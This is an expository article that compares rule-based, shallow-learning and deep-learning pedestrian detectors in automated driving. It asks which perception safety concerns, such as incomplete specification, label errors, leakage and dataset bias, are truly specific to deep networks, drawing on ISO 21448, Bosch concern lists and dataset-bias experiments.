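# Which perception safety concerns in automated driving are specific to deep learning

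## How vehicles perceived the road before deep learning, and what the lists of concerns claim

Perception is the part of an automated driving system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, including the course of the lane, nearby objects and their speeds, and traffic signs. Planning software then uses that description to steer and brake. Most developers now build camera perception with deep neural networks, many-layered models that learn from example images which features to use and how to make decisions from them. Earlier systems used classical computer vision. Engineers either wrote the decision rules by hand (rule-based perception) or designed the image features by hand and trained a simple classifier on them (shallow learning).

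Safety engineers' lists of weaknesses in deep networks used for perception usually include incomplete specification, biased data, sensitivity to changes in the image, unreliable confidence scores and opacity. Several of these may not be specific to deep networks. For example, a hand-written rule can be incomplete, and a small classifier can learn from biased data. This matters in practice because a manufacturer that runs an older method alongside the network as a safeguard is protected only against the weaknesses that the two do not share.

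### One pedestrian, three detectors

A lidar sensor sends out laser pulses and measures the distance to whatever reflects them, which yields a cloud of points. Rule-based perception processes that cloud in fixed steps. The software removes the points on the road surface, groups the remaining points into clusters by closeness, fits a box around each cluster, and classifies it using written conditions. A rule might count a cluster as a pedestrian if it is 0.3 to 1 metre wide, 1 to 2.1 metres tall and slower than 3 metres per second (these numbers are only illustrative). A radar version groups echoes by position and speed and may add a condition on the strength of the echo. When such a detector misses someone, an engineer can trace which condition failed. No step involves training in the usual sense, although engineers do fit the rules to data in a small way by manually adjusting the limits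 until the results on recorded drives look right.

The best-known shallow detector for the same task comes from Dalal and Triggs (2005), in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*. It works on camera images and rests on the observation that a person's outline shows up as a characteristic arrangement of edges. The steps are these:

1. Cut a window of 64 by 128 pixels out of the image.
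2. At each pixel, compute the horizontal and vertical change in brightness, without smoothing the image first. Together they give the gradient, which has a strength and a direction. In a colour image, keep the colour channel with the strongest gradient.
3. Divide the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels. For each cell, build a histogram with nine bins for the direction of the gradient. Strong gradients count for more, and each one spreads its vote over neighbouring bins.
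4. Join the cells into blocks of two by two. The blocks overlap by half, so the window holds 7 × 15 = 105 of them. Rescale the 36 values in each block to a common contrast, so that a person in shade and a person in sunlight give similar numbers.
5. String all the values together into one list x, which has 105 × 36 = 3,780 entries.
6. Compute the score f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight for each entry and b is a constant. If the score exceeds a threshold, report a pedestrian.

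The detector repeats this at every position and at several image sizes. Steps 1 to 5 are the engineers' design. Only the 3,781 numbers in w and b come from training, and the method that finds them is a linear support vector machine. It takes windows with a person (label y = +1) and windows without one (y = −1) and minimises

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)).

The sum adds a penalty for every training window whose score lies on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. Minimising ½‖w‖² widens the gap that the boundary leaves between the two groups, and C sets how much weight training errors get relative to the width of that gap.

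Dalal and Triggs refined their hand-designed features by experiment, varying each stage of the detector and measuring the effect. They found that fine gradients, fine direction bins, fairly coarse spatial cells and strong local contrast correction all mattered. Their detector separated people from background almost perfectly on MIT's pedestrian dataset, which left that dataset of little use for further comparison, so they introduced a new one. Other shallow detectors of the period also combined hand-designed features with a learned classifier, but they used sums over rectangles in several transformed copies of the image instead of histograms, and boosting, which combines many weak classifiers, instead of a support vector machine.

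A deep neural network takes raw pixels as input. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer using weights, applies a non-linear function and passes the result on. The last layer outputs the prediction, such as a box around each object and a probability for each class. To train the network, developers collect images on which people have drawn the correct boxes, then adjust all the weights step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the drawn boxes. Developers don't design features such as gradient histograms by hand, though the early layers may learn something similar or something quite different.

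The scale also differs. A network that assigns one of c classes to each pixel of an n-pixel image, with k values per pixel, takes in n·k numbers and outputs n·c. For a two-megapixel colour camera and twenty classes, that is six million numbers in and forty million out. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, consider the space of possible functions between such inputs and outputs too large to analyse exhaustively.

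These detectors are useful to compare because they differ in how much engineers specify by hand. In rule-based lidar perception, engineers write both the features and the decision rule. In the gradient-histogram detector, they write the features, and a support vector machine learns the decision rule from data. The deep network learns both. A problem that appears in the gradient-histogram detector but not in the rule-based one therefore points to learning from data, while a problem that appears only in the deep network points to depth.

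### From a weakness to a hazard

All of these detectors can miss the person at the kerb even when they work as built. The older automotive safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken circuit or a programming error. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), covers fault-free systems and gives a model of how they come to cause harm.

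The chain begins with a functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the specification or a limit of performance. It can have no effect for years, until a triggering condition, meaning specific circumstances in a driving scene, activates it. The component then gives a wrong output, which the standard calls an output insufficiency. Alone or together with wrong outputs from other components, this contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. That behaviour creates a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. Harm occurs only if the behaviour can hurt someone in that scene and nobody regains control in time.

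FAME's *Triggering condition* (2024), an entry in a glossary of automated driving, gives the example of an automatic emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The road sign in that position is the triggering condition, the false detection is the wrong output, and the needless braking is the hazardous behaviour. Harm results if a following driver cannot stop. The example does not depend on how the system recognises vehicles, because a rule applied to radar data and a neural network applied to camera images could both make this mistake.

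The same holds for the causes that ISO lists in the introduction to the standard: failure to perceive the environment correctly, poor robustness to variations in sensor input, "heuristics used for fusion", diverse environmental conditions, and unexpected decisions by the algorithm. Fusion merges data from several sensors, and a heuristic for it is typically a hand-written rule. ISO then singles out machine learning as a field to which these causes apply "in particular". It added this emphasis after the draft that went out for a vote. That draft, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), states only that the causes also apply to machine learning, and its table of hazard sources has no separate row for artificial intelligence. The final table has one, beside the general row for functional insufficiencies. This wording proves little about detectors, but it shows that ISO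 treats learned perception as a prominent case of a general problem.

A safety concern comes one step before this chain. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* for an underlying issue that either directly causes a functional insufficiency or makes the system too opaque for anyone to assess its safety well. In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, a network fails to recognise a sign requiring the vehicle to stop, and the underlying concern is that the training data held no similar signs. The 2021 draft of the standard uses nearly the same case, a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs, as an example of a gap in the specification rather than in the training data.

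### Nine concerns, then fourteen

Willers and colleagues, a team at the car supplier Bosch, listed nine concerns:

- the data approximate the real world poorly;
- the world changes after training;
- nobody can comprehend the network's behaviour;
- its behaviour in rare critical situations is unknown;
- its confidence information is unreliable;
- it is brittle, so that noise, weather or a deliberate manipulation can overturn its output;
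- developers separate test data from training data inadequately;
- the result depends on the quality of the labels;
- the usual metrics ignore safety, so that a missed pedestrian 500 metres away counts as much as one directly in front of the car.

Willers and colleagues write in a footnote that "a large amount of the safety concerns" may also apply to other kinds of machine learning, but they do not say which. In the main text they trace the functional insufficiencies to the inherent design of deep learning, in which the algorithm approximates the joint distribution of inputs and labels from a finite dataset and errs wherever the approximation is poor. Little in that account is specific to deep networks. A support vector machine fits a boundary rather than a whole distribution, but it also learns from a finite dataset and errs where that dataset is misleading. For the underlying theory they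 cite a 2004 introduction to statistical learning by Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi, published well before deep networks became dominant in computer vision. Only the concern about comprehension includes an explicit contrast with older methods. They argue that an engineer can derive a causal relation between the data and the output of a rule-based function, but that this is hardly possible for a network.

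Four years later Abrecht and colleagues, also at Bosch, revised the list. They kept six concerns unchanged, expanded three into six, and added two, for a total of fourteen. They also sorted the concerns into four categories and attributed each category either to any component of an automated driving system or to deep learning specifically. The table lists all fourteen concerns with these attributions. The operational design domain, which appears in the first rows, is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work.

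| Concern | What can go wrong | Category | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited specifiability of the operational design domain | No description captures every relevant property of the road | Open-world context | Any component |
| Insufficient coverage of that domain | Finite data miss parts of it, above all rare events | Open-world context | Any component |
| Distributional shift over time | Seasons, fashions, vehicles and ageing sensors change the input | Open-world context | Any component |
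| Leakage in the development cycle | Test data overlap with training data or steer development | Data preparation | Deep learning |
| Insufficient labelling quality | Wrong labels distort both training and testing | Data preparation | Deep learning |
| Susceptibility to data biases | Imbalances in the data shape the model in unintended ways | Data preparation | Deep learning |
| Domain mismatch | Development data come from another camera, region or simulator | Data preparation | Deep learning |
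| Idiosyncrasies of model building | Choices of loss, data or architecture have side effects | Network characteristics | Deep learning |
| Uncertainty quantification | Stated confidence does not match how often the model is right | Network characteristics | Deep learning |
| Brittleness | Changes that leave the scene's meaning intact overturn the output | Network characteristics | Deep learning |
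| Incomprehensibility | Nobody can follow how an output arises | Network characteristics | Deep learning |
| Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | The built system differs from what developers wanted or wrote down | Analysis and evaluation | Any component |
| Safety-agnostic evaluation | Average scores hide the dangerous errors | Analysis and evaluation | Any component |
| Unknown predictions for rare cases | Too few examples exist to test them | Analysis and evaluation | Any component |

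By this count, six concerns apply to any component and eight are specific to deep learning. Abrecht and colleagues write that the residual risk from unknown events in the open world affects every automated driving system, not only those that use neural networks.

The boundary between concerns specific to deep learning and those that apply to any component is harder to defend in detail. The revision splits the 2020 concern that the data approximate the real world poorly into four. It attributes limited specifiability and insufficient coverage to the open world, and so to any component, but data bias and domain mismatch to deep learning. Similarly, Abrecht and colleagues count an ageing sensor under shift over time, a problem for any component, and a switch to a different camera under domain mismatch, a problem specific to deep learning. Yet both changes can also affect a hand-set brightness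 threshold, which involves no deep learning. Conversely, the table attributes misalignment to any component, although the central argument for it rests on a contrast with rule-based algorithms. Engineers implement those algorithms explicitly, whereas a network acquires its function implicitly through training, so two networks with equal scores can fail differently (the problem of underspecification).

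Abrecht and colleagues attribute incomprehensibility to depth more clearly than they do any other concern. They argue that deep networks are hard to understand because learned features replace feature extractors that people had designed and understood, and because the large number of neurons with non-linear functions between them obscures how features lead to an output. Neither reason applies to the gradient histogram with its single layer of weights, although shallow classifiers can be opaque in other ways.

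Abrecht and colleagues sort concerns by source so that a company can assign each one to the right team, such as systems engineers for the open road and data engineers for the datasets. They were not writing a history of detectors. Few companies in 2024 would have considered a support vector machine for the job, so "deep learning-specific" mostly distinguishes the trained component from the planner or the brake controller. The label is adequate for that purpose, but it becomes misleading if readers infer that eight of the fourteen concerns would disappear if the network were removed. Abrecht and colleagues report that their framework has already informed ISO PAS 8800, a specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, so other engineers may well encounter the categories without that context.

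### Wrong labels and leaked test images in a support vector machine

Two of the eight concerns are easy to check against the gradient-histogram detector, because the effect follows from the training formula.

Label errors affect detectors that learn from labelled examples, whether or not they use deep learning. Suppose a training window shows a person so clearly that the current score is f(x) = 3. With the correct label, y = +1, the window adds max(0, 1 − 3) = 0 to the loss and does not change the weights. If the annotator overlooked the person and the window was labelled y = −1, it adds max(0, 1 + 3) = 4. To reduce that loss, training has to shift the weights away from the edges that mark a pedestrian, and the clearer the person, the larger the loss. One such window among thousands has little effect, but if annotators systematically skip people partly hidden behind parked cars, the detector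 learns to skip them too. Abrecht and colleagues introduce the concern as one of supervised learning and call label errors a known problem in machine learning, which fits this mechanism better than the category they put it in.

Leakage works much the same way. A camera that records ten frames a second produces thirty nearly identical pictures of someone who waits at the kerb for three seconds. If developers split the frames at random between the training and test sets, the test partly measures whether the detector recognises people from its training data. Willers and colleagues add that test data can leak more subtly, without any shared frames, when developers keep training until the test score looks good enough and so fit the detector to the test set. Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes, avoids overlap by assigning each city to only one part of the data. This precaution is as necessary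 for a detector with 3,781 learned numbers as for one with a hundred million.

Label errors and data leakage also affect rule-based perception, but less severely. Wrong labels don't change a hand-written rule, but they do distort the count of its misses, and engineers who tune its thresholds on the same drives they later use to test it will overestimate its performance. A deep network can memorize much more detail from individual images, so a leaked frame probably inflates its test score more than a template matcher's. It also needs far more labels, which gives annotators more chances to make mistakes. Both problems are therefore more worrying with deep networks, but they aren't specific to them.

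### The claim in a recent paper

At least one recent paper still attributes such problems to neural networks themselves. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) work with five limitations: lack of generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. They adopt a definition under which an insufficiency is "inherent to the technology of DNNs" (deep neural networks). But they divide the causes into nature, meaning the architecture, and nurture, meaning biased data, too little training or poor labelling, and they expect better data or training to fix many of the problems caused by nurture.

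That division nearly separates depth from data, but Pavlitska and colleagues do not compare deep networks with older detectors. Their causes of nurture apply to any trained classifier, and so does one of their causes of nature. They suggest that deliberately manipulated images may succeed because linear decision boundaries in high-dimensional spaces are fragile. The gradient-histogram detector also uses a linear boundary, in 3,780 dimensions.

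The hazard analysis by Pavlitska and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They list the hazard for lack of generalisation as a system failing to detect objects in unseen conditions and colliding. For lack of efficiency, a perception result arrives too late for braking, and for lack of plausibility, a false obstacle sets off a wrong manoeuvre. An engineer could copy these entries unchanged into the safety file of a lidar rule. The entry for explainability, where nobody can debug the model and failure modes stay hidden, would be harder to apply to a rule that people can read line by line.

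### Old problem, larger problem or new problem

A concern may be specific to deep learning even if older systems had the same hazard, because different mechanisms can lead to the same collision. A rule-based lidar system may miss a pedestrian in fog because droplets scatter the laser light, while a neural network using camera images may miss the same pedestrian because its training images included little fog. Three questions help determine whether a concern is specific to deep learning.

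1. Did rule-based perception have the problem? If it did, by the same mechanism, learning from data cannot be the original source. The open road is the likelier one, or the general difficulty of specifying and testing anything that has to work there.
2. Did shallow learning have it? A problem that the support vector machine shares and the written rules lack comes from learning from data. If the support vector machine lacks it too, depth becomes the main suspect.
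3. Is the difference one of kind or of degree? A concern is new in kind if older methods lacked its mechanism altogether, and new in degree if they had the mechanism in a weaker form.

Wrong labels, for example, affect a written rule only through testing and tuning, but they affect support vector machines and deep networks directly through training, with more at stake for deep networks. The concern is new in degree and comes mainly from learning from data. Concerns do not necessarily grow with depth. A network trained on many thousands of varied pedestrians may cover the open road better than a rule with three limits, which would reduce the old problem of incomplete coverage.

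A detector from 2005 and one from 2024 differ in depth, but also in the number of training images, the task and often the sensor. The cleanest evidence on the effect of depth comes from experiments that keep the data fixed and change only the method. Without such experiments, an apparent effect of depth may be an effect of scale.

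## The pedestrian that no specification could fully define

Some engineers had given up on a complete written description of road objects before deep networks reached production cars. In *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (2012), Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues asked whether systems that monitor the road could satisfy ISO 26262, the safety standard that ISO had published in November 2011. The team, from Bosch and the testing company TÜV SÜD, concluded that functions based on cameras, radar or ultrasound would always misjudge some situations, however much sensors and computers improved.

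Spanfelner and colleagues focus on models, the simplified descriptions that engineers use to get from a goal to a design. They consider the physical vehicle models behind systems like anti-lock brakes complete enough to show that a design is safe. A system that reacts to its surroundings needs a model of whatever it may meet there, and that model can fail in different ways.

A specification can be oversimplified even when the system doesn't learn from data, as with an airbag. Airbag designers commonly represent an accident as an acceleration above a certain threshold in a certain direction. In a case that Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 2009, a pothole produced the same acceleration, and the airbag opened, which led to an accident. The airbag had apparently worked as specified.

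A model can also be underspecified, and Spanfelner and colleagues put object recognition in this category. Nobody can describe every object and its class, so engineers pick out some distinguishing factors and collect samples of how these combine. They then choose a family of functions and adjust its parameters, either by machine learning or by hand through experiments, until the system performs well on the samples. Even a database of thousands of hours of classified driving covers a tiny part of what can happen, and the developers have specified nothing for the rest. To show the risk, Spanfelner and colleagues fit a straight line to a few points that lie on a sine curve. The line matches the points well, but no choice of slope and offset will make it follow the curve.

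Willers and colleagues later gave the same difficulty as a reason for using deep learning. In their view, nobody can specify all the ways a pedestrian may appear in sensor data well enough for a rule-based algorithm to always recognise one. Incomplete specification was therefore a problem before deep learning, and engineers adopted deep networks partly to get around it.

### Repairing a rule

The illustrative lidar rule accepts clusters that are 0.3 to 1 metre wide, 1 to 2.1 metres tall and slower than 3 metres per second.

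A two-year-old about 0.85 metres tall fails the height condition. An engineer can lower the limit to 0.8 metres, but then litter bins, bollards and large dogs also count as pedestrians, and the car brakes for them. Requiring movement would exclude the bins and bollards, but also a child standing still at the kerb.

A wheelchair user, at perhaps 1.3 metres, is tall enough to meet the rule. The chair is about 0.7 metres wide from the front, which is within the width limit, but about 1.1 metres from the side, which exceeds it. The rule therefore accepts someone rolling along the pavement towards the car but rejects the same person crossing the road in front of it. Raising the width limit to 1.2 metres fixes this, but the rule then also accepts electrical cabinets and shopping trolleys as pedestrians.

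Someone pushing a bicycle across the road appears as a cluster of sensor points nearly 1.8 metres wide. A woman was doing this when an Uber test vehicle killed her in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. If the rule for pedestrians allowed clusters up to 1.8 metres wide, it would include her, but also the rear ends of small parked cars. An engineer could write a separate rule for a tall, narrow shape joined to a long, low one, but a lamp post with a bicycle chained to it also fits that description.

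The repairs have such serious drawbacks because the rule accepts a whole rectangle of sizes on a chart of width against height. The original limits enclose a rectangle of 0.7 by 1.1 metres. Lowering the minimum height to 0.8 metres and raising the maximum width to 1.8 metres enlarges it to 1.5 by 1.3 metres, about two and a half times the area. The engineer wanted to include a few more kinds of people, but the rule now accepts every object whose dimensions fall within the larger rectangle.

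Further conditions can exclude corners of the rectangle, but they cannot separate a wheelchair user from a cabinet of the same width, height and speed, because the rule uses no other information. Cameras provide more detail, but the problem remains. Spanfelner and colleagues mention two real objects that produce the same pattern of edges in a video signal, although only one of them is ever an obstacle. The gradient histogram describes an object in much finer detail than three measurements do, yet it too can give similar values for a person and for something else.

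### Required, specified and implemented behaviour

Two separate gaps can cause such errors. The intention gap lies between what developers want and what they write down. The implementation gap lies between what they write down and what the finished component does.

Stellet, Brade and colleagues (2019), in *Formalisation and algorithmic approach to the automated driving validation problem*, distinguish required, specified and implemented behaviour and trace the gaps between them to false assumptions. Abrecht and colleagues call this the three-circle model and apply it to deep networks. Each circle can be thought of as a set of pairs of a scene and an output. The first contains the pairs whose output is right for the scene, the second those whose output follows from the specification, and the third those the component produces. Ideally the circles would coincide. The table applies the three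 circles to the original lidar rule.

| Required | Specified | Implemented | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | An adult walks across the road and the detector reports a pedestrian |
| No | Yes | Yes | The detector rejects a crossing wheelchair user because the cluster is 1.1 metres wide, as the rule requires |
| No | No | Yes | An adult in a dark coat reflects too few laser pulses, the measured cluster is only 0.9 metres tall, and the detector rejects it |
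| Yes | No | Yes | A toddler stands against a hedge 1.2 metres high, the software merges the two into one cluster and reports a pedestrian |

The wheelchair user is an example of the intention gap. Checking the code against the rule would not reveal the error, because the code implements the rule correctly. The adult in the dark coat is an example of the implementation gap, because the rule covers a person of that height but the software still misses them.

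The toddler by the hedge is a less obvious danger. Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, use a similar diagram with circles for valid, expected and effective behaviour, and warn about outputs that are right by chance. The detector passes a test with this toddler, which appears to confirm that it handles small children, but it would miss the same child away from the hedge.

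### How much of the intention gap comes from the road

Poddey and colleagues attribute much of the intention gap to the car's surroundings. The open road has an unlimited number of properties and interactions, and new ones appear after a product goes on sale. People can often decide what a car should do in a situation described to them, but they cannot list all the relevant situations beforehand.

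Abrecht and colleagues add that the description has to become more detailed as it approaches the sensor. For planning, it can list an intersection's lanes, signs, traffic lights and road users. For camera perception, it must also cover lighting, weather, colours and textures. At the pixel level the combinations are practically endless, so developers can only describe the operational design domain roughly and must hope that recordings from varied real conditions include the details nobody specified. Abrecht and colleagues regard this difficulty as independent of the algorithm that processes the data.

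The lidar rule involved no learning and still missed the child and the wheelchair user, which supports the view that the specification gap comes from the road environment. Vague goals also contribute to the gap. In an example from Spanfelner and colleagues, engineers start with the goal of preventing unintended emergency braking. They have to turn "unintended" into something a computer can check, such as braking when the system has detected no obstacle. That definition already depends on an assumption about which braking is harmful.

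The choice of sensor and features also determines which details of the road can cause errors. Poddey and colleagues observe that metal structures may be relevant to a radar while heat radiation may be irrelevant. Spanfelner and colleagues describe radars that could mistake a drinks can or a gully cover for a car because they did not measure height. The colour of a coat against its background is irrelevant to a rule about size and speed, but it affects any detector that relies on edges in a camera image. A deep network that takes in raw pixels is exposed to many more such details than the lidar rule is, but most of that difference comes from using a camera and also applies to a support vector machine on camera images.

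### A specification made of examples

The implementation gap depends more on the method. For a hand-written rule, an engineer can give the software clusters 0.99 and 1.01 metres wide and check that it accepts one and rejects the other. The rule defines an output for every possible cluster, even if that output is sometimes wrong. Some gap remains because removing the ground, forming clusters and fitting boxes can interact in unplanned ways, as with the toddler and the hedge, but the engineers can still compare the result with a complete written rule.

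A neural network has no written specification that fully defines its behavior, because the data, the loss and the architecture only partly specify the function that training produces. Abrecht and colleagues also see this as an advantage, because developers can use networks for tasks that nobody can specify in detail.

The gradient-histogram detector already had only its labelled training windows as a specification. A grey-scale window has 8,192 pixels, each with 256 possible brightness levels, so there are about 10^19,728 possible windows. A training set of a million would cover practically none of them. For the rest, 3,781 numbers that no engineer chose determine the output. The detector may classify every training window correctly and still miss wheelchair users without breaking any written requirement, because none existed.

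Spanfelner and colleagues closely describe this procedure of choosing a family of functions and then tuning its parameters on samples, though they do not name support vector machines. They also explain why ordinary software testing reveals so little about the result. Testing every untrained neuron of a neural network confirms only that each one behaves as a neuron should. When engineers tune parameters by hand, module tests confirm that the function works as programmed, but not that the parameters are right. For a support vector machine, a test could confirm that the software multiplies and adds correctly without showing that the weights distinguish people from other objects.

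By this argument, even the lidar rule has a small implementation gap of the learned kind if engineers tuned its limits on recorded drives. But it has only five limits, and a reviewer can understand and dispute each one. The reviewer might object, for instance, that a maximum height of 2.1 metres excludes a father with a child on his shoulders. A reviewer of the gradient-histogram detector can find out which part of the window and which edge direction a weight belongs to, but could hardly say whether it should be 0.02 or 0.03.

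Engineers can prove some properties of the support vector machine detector without testing it, because they wrote its features by hand. If every pixel becomes brighter by the same amount and none reaches the maximum, the differences between neighbouring pixels stay the same, and so do the histograms and the score, whatever weights the training has found. An ordinary deep network has no such guarantee, since it may learn to use absolute brightness. Its developers can train it on brightened images and measure the effect, but that again gives them only evidence from samples.

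The support vector machine therefore already had the learned form of the implementation gap, and deep networks widen it because less of their behaviour is written down. Poddey and colleagues come close to this view in a footnote, where they say that a model built from observations leaves a gap comparable to the one left by a model built through reasoning. Their claim is conceptual, and neither they nor Spanfelner and colleagues measured either gap. The two papers are also not independent evidence, since Wolfgang Branz of Bosch co-wrote both. He also co-wrote the paper by Stellet and colleagues, and Abrecht's team works at Bosch too.

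### Tests built on the same assumptions

Testing may miss what the specification leaves out, because the people who plan the tests often share the assumptions of the people who wrote the specification. An engineer who did not think of wheelchair users when setting the width limit may not think of them when planning test drives. Poddey and colleagues call the result a misleading argument, because the passed tests seem to support a false belief. They consider this worse than having too little evidence, which developers would at least notice.

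If a learned detector's training and test images come from the same recording campaign, a group of people missing from one set will probably be missing from the other. Keeping the two sets strictly separate does not help, because the group is in neither.

Poddey and colleagues recommend writing down the assumptions behind each design step and monitoring them with methods that do not depend on the same model. For the lidar rule, a monitor might record every object that moves at walking pace along a pavement but fits no class. If many of the recordings show wheelchairs, the engineers learn that the rule omits them before the omission causes an accident.

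Developers' options depend on where the information was lost. According to Poddey and colleagues, refining a later step cannot restore what an earlier step left out, so developers have to return to that earlier step. For example, if the lidar software deletes all points below 0.9 metres to remove clutter, a better classifier still cannot detect the toddler, whether an engineer writes the classifier or a network learns it.

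### Requirements based on human sight

Developers can still write precise requirements for parts of the task, even if nobody can define a pedestrian completely. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) derives such requirements from human performance. If a change to an image does not affect people's ability to recognise an object, it should not affect the vision component's ability either.

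The first step in turning this into a testable requirement is to measure how much an image has changed. Hu and colleagues call this measure visual change. It is 0 if people cannot notice the change or if the change improves the image. Otherwise, it is 1 minus a standard score for how much visual information the altered image preserves, so higher values mean greater damage. The measure puts frost, blur and noise on one scale, although the software that simulates them has quite different settings for each.

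Hu and colleagues then selected eight changes using a checklist of hazards in computer vision. About 2,000 people looked at original and altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they showed a car. For each type of change, the researchers sorted the photographs by visual change and looked for the point where human accuracy fell significantly below its level on the originals. For frost this point was 0.84. The resulting requirement is that a component must be at least as accurate on frosted images with a visual change of up to 0.84 as on the original images.

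Hu and colleagues tested 13 trained image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95 percent confidence. Some came close, such as ResNet50, a widely used deep network that was right on 99.57 percent of the original images and 99.07 percent of the frosted ones. Hu and colleagues were not surprised by the failures, because nobody had trained these models on the full range of changes that people tolerate.

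The method treats the component as a black box, so an engineer could also apply it to a support vector machine. A second type of requirement is only that the component give the same answer before and after the change, so it does not need correct labels. But the thresholds depend on the images, so a manufacturer would have to repeat the experiment with images from its own cameras. On a dataset of much smaller images, the limit for frost was 0.61.

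A more serious limitation for the problem of defining a pedestrian is that both types of requirement compare a component's results on altered images with its own results on the originals. A detector that misses every wheelchair user in both clear and frosted images can pass because its accuracy has not dropped. The method can reveal unwanted behaviour under the changes that engineers have listed, but engineers still have to decide which people and objects belong in the test images.

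### Safety without a complete definition

Spanfelner and colleagues proposed accepting that some errors will remain and limiting how often they lead to harm. Developers would identify the factors that impair recognition, test combinations of them, and use the results to estimate how often the whole vehicle would violate a safety goal. They would compare this estimate with an accepted rate and keep monitoring the vehicles after release. For the drinks can, they could restrict emergency braking to moving objects, but this would also prevent emergency braking for stationary cars. Alternatively, they could show that the combination of angle, distance and speed at which a can would trigger the brakes is rare.

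ISO 21448 follows a similar approach. According to Abrecht and colleagues, it requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and to monitor vehicles in use for new risks. These requirements apply to hand-written rules as much as to neural networks. ISO/PAS 8800, which specifically covers artificial intelligence, was still in preparation when Abrecht and colleagues wrote.

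## Dataset bias measured with hand-designed and with learned features

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a collection of images and the world it should represent. A detector trained on the collection also learns its peculiarities. If a manufacturer records all its training images in one city in summer, the detector may depend on light clothing or the look of the local pavements.

Abrecht and colleagues list susceptibility to data biases as specific to deep learning. However, researchers measured the effects of dataset bias on support vector machines in 2011, a year before a deep network's success in the ImageNet competition changed the field. Others later repeated parts of the experiment with deep features and with modern networks, so dataset bias is one of the few concerns measured both before and after that change.

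### A classifier that names the dataset

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a linear support vector machine to identify which of twelve well-known collections an image came from, using 1,000 images from each. If all the collections were fair samples of the same visual world, no method could do better than guessing, which is right 8 percent of the time. They tried four hand-designed descriptions of the image, including tiny thumbnails and counts of typical gradient-histogram patches. The best one reached 39 percent accuracy on new images, and accuracy was still rising as they added training data.

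Some of this difference is unsurprising, because one collection may contain more city streets and another more countryside. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five collections. The classifier still identified the right collection 61 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and cars in LabelMe were often partly hidden by small objects.

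To measure the effect on a detector, they trained the gradient-histogram detector of Dalal and Triggs on one collection and tested it on six, including that one. The score was average precision, which is 100 if the detector ranks every real object above every false alarm and falls as false alarms rank higher. For people, it averaged 71.1 on the collection used for training and 45.6 on the other five. For cars, it fell from 72.4 to 44.8, a relative loss of 38 percent (the paper's table prints 48, apparently a slip).

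These drops also depend on how hard the test images are. A person detector trained on the PASCAL VOC collection scored 56.3 on PASCAL's own images and 59.8 on images from the other collections, because PASCAL's images were more difficult. Keeping the test images fixed and changing only the training collection gives a fairer comparison. On PASCAL's images, person detectors trained on the other five collections averaged 31.9, about 24 points below the detector trained on PASCAL.

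Torralba and Efros suggest that dataset bias arises because collectors choose certain kinds of scenes, photographers favour certain viewpoints, and annotators disagree about what a category includes. The background examples matter too, since a detector learns what a car is partly from pictures without one. To test this, they kept the cars and people in the test images the same but drew the background examples from all six collections. Performance fell by about 20 percent for three of the collections. Similarly, a pedestrian detector whose training streets had no bollards might mistake a bollard for a person.

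None of these experiments involved a deep network. They measured differences between collections but could not measure how far any collection was from the real world. Torralba and Efros point out that doing so would require a dataset of the real world, which could itself be biased.

### The same classifier with deep features

*A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues, 2015) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It used the same linear support vector machine with different features. The older features were SIFT word counts. SIFT describes a small image patch by its gradients, and the software counts how often each of 1,000 typical patches occurs. The newer features, called DeCAF, were the outputs of 4,096 neurons in a late layer of the deep network that had succeeded in the 2012 competition.

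The network had already learned its features from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million images, so any advantage the deep features show in this comparison may come partly from the extra data.

With twelve collections, the classifier identified an image's source much more accurately from deep features than from SIFT counts. Both kinds of feature worked well for collections photographed in a laboratory, but deep features also separated collections that the SIFT classifier often confused. The difference remained when Tommasi and colleagues used only 40 object types shared by four collections.

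They then trained cow and car detectors on one collection and tested them on others. The table gives the results for detectors trained on ETH80, a laboratory collection whose cars are toys.

| Object and features | Average precision on ETH80 | Mean on three other collections | Relative drop | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, SIFT | 29.8 | 2.2 | 92.6% | 0.57 |
| Cow, deep | 90.1 | 6.7 | 92.5% | 0.70 |
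| Car, SIFT | 98.5 | 16.4 | 83.4% | 0.69 |
| Car, deep | 100.0 | 48.6 | 51.3% | 0.62 |

For cows, the relative drop is almost the same with both kinds of features, but the deep features lose 83 points and the SIFT counts only 28. Tommasi and colleagues considered the relative drop misleading for this reason and proposed a cross-dataset measure, CD, based on the absolute difference:

CD = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Self − Mean Others)/100)).

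Self is the score on the training collection, and Mean Others is the average score on the other collections. If the two are equal, CD is 0.5, and higher values indicate more bias. For the cow detector with SIFT counts, the difference of 27.6 gives 1/(1 + e^(−0.276)) = 0.57. With deep features, the difference of 83.4 gives 0.70, close to the maximum of 0.73 that CD reaches at the largest possible difference, 100.

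The SIFT detector's score also had little room to fall. Each test contained 18 cow images and 1,000 others, so ranking them at random would score about 1.8. The SIFT detector scored between 2.0 and 2.3 on the other collections, barely above chance. The deep detector scored slightly higher, at 5.3 to 7.7, but was still too inaccurate to use.

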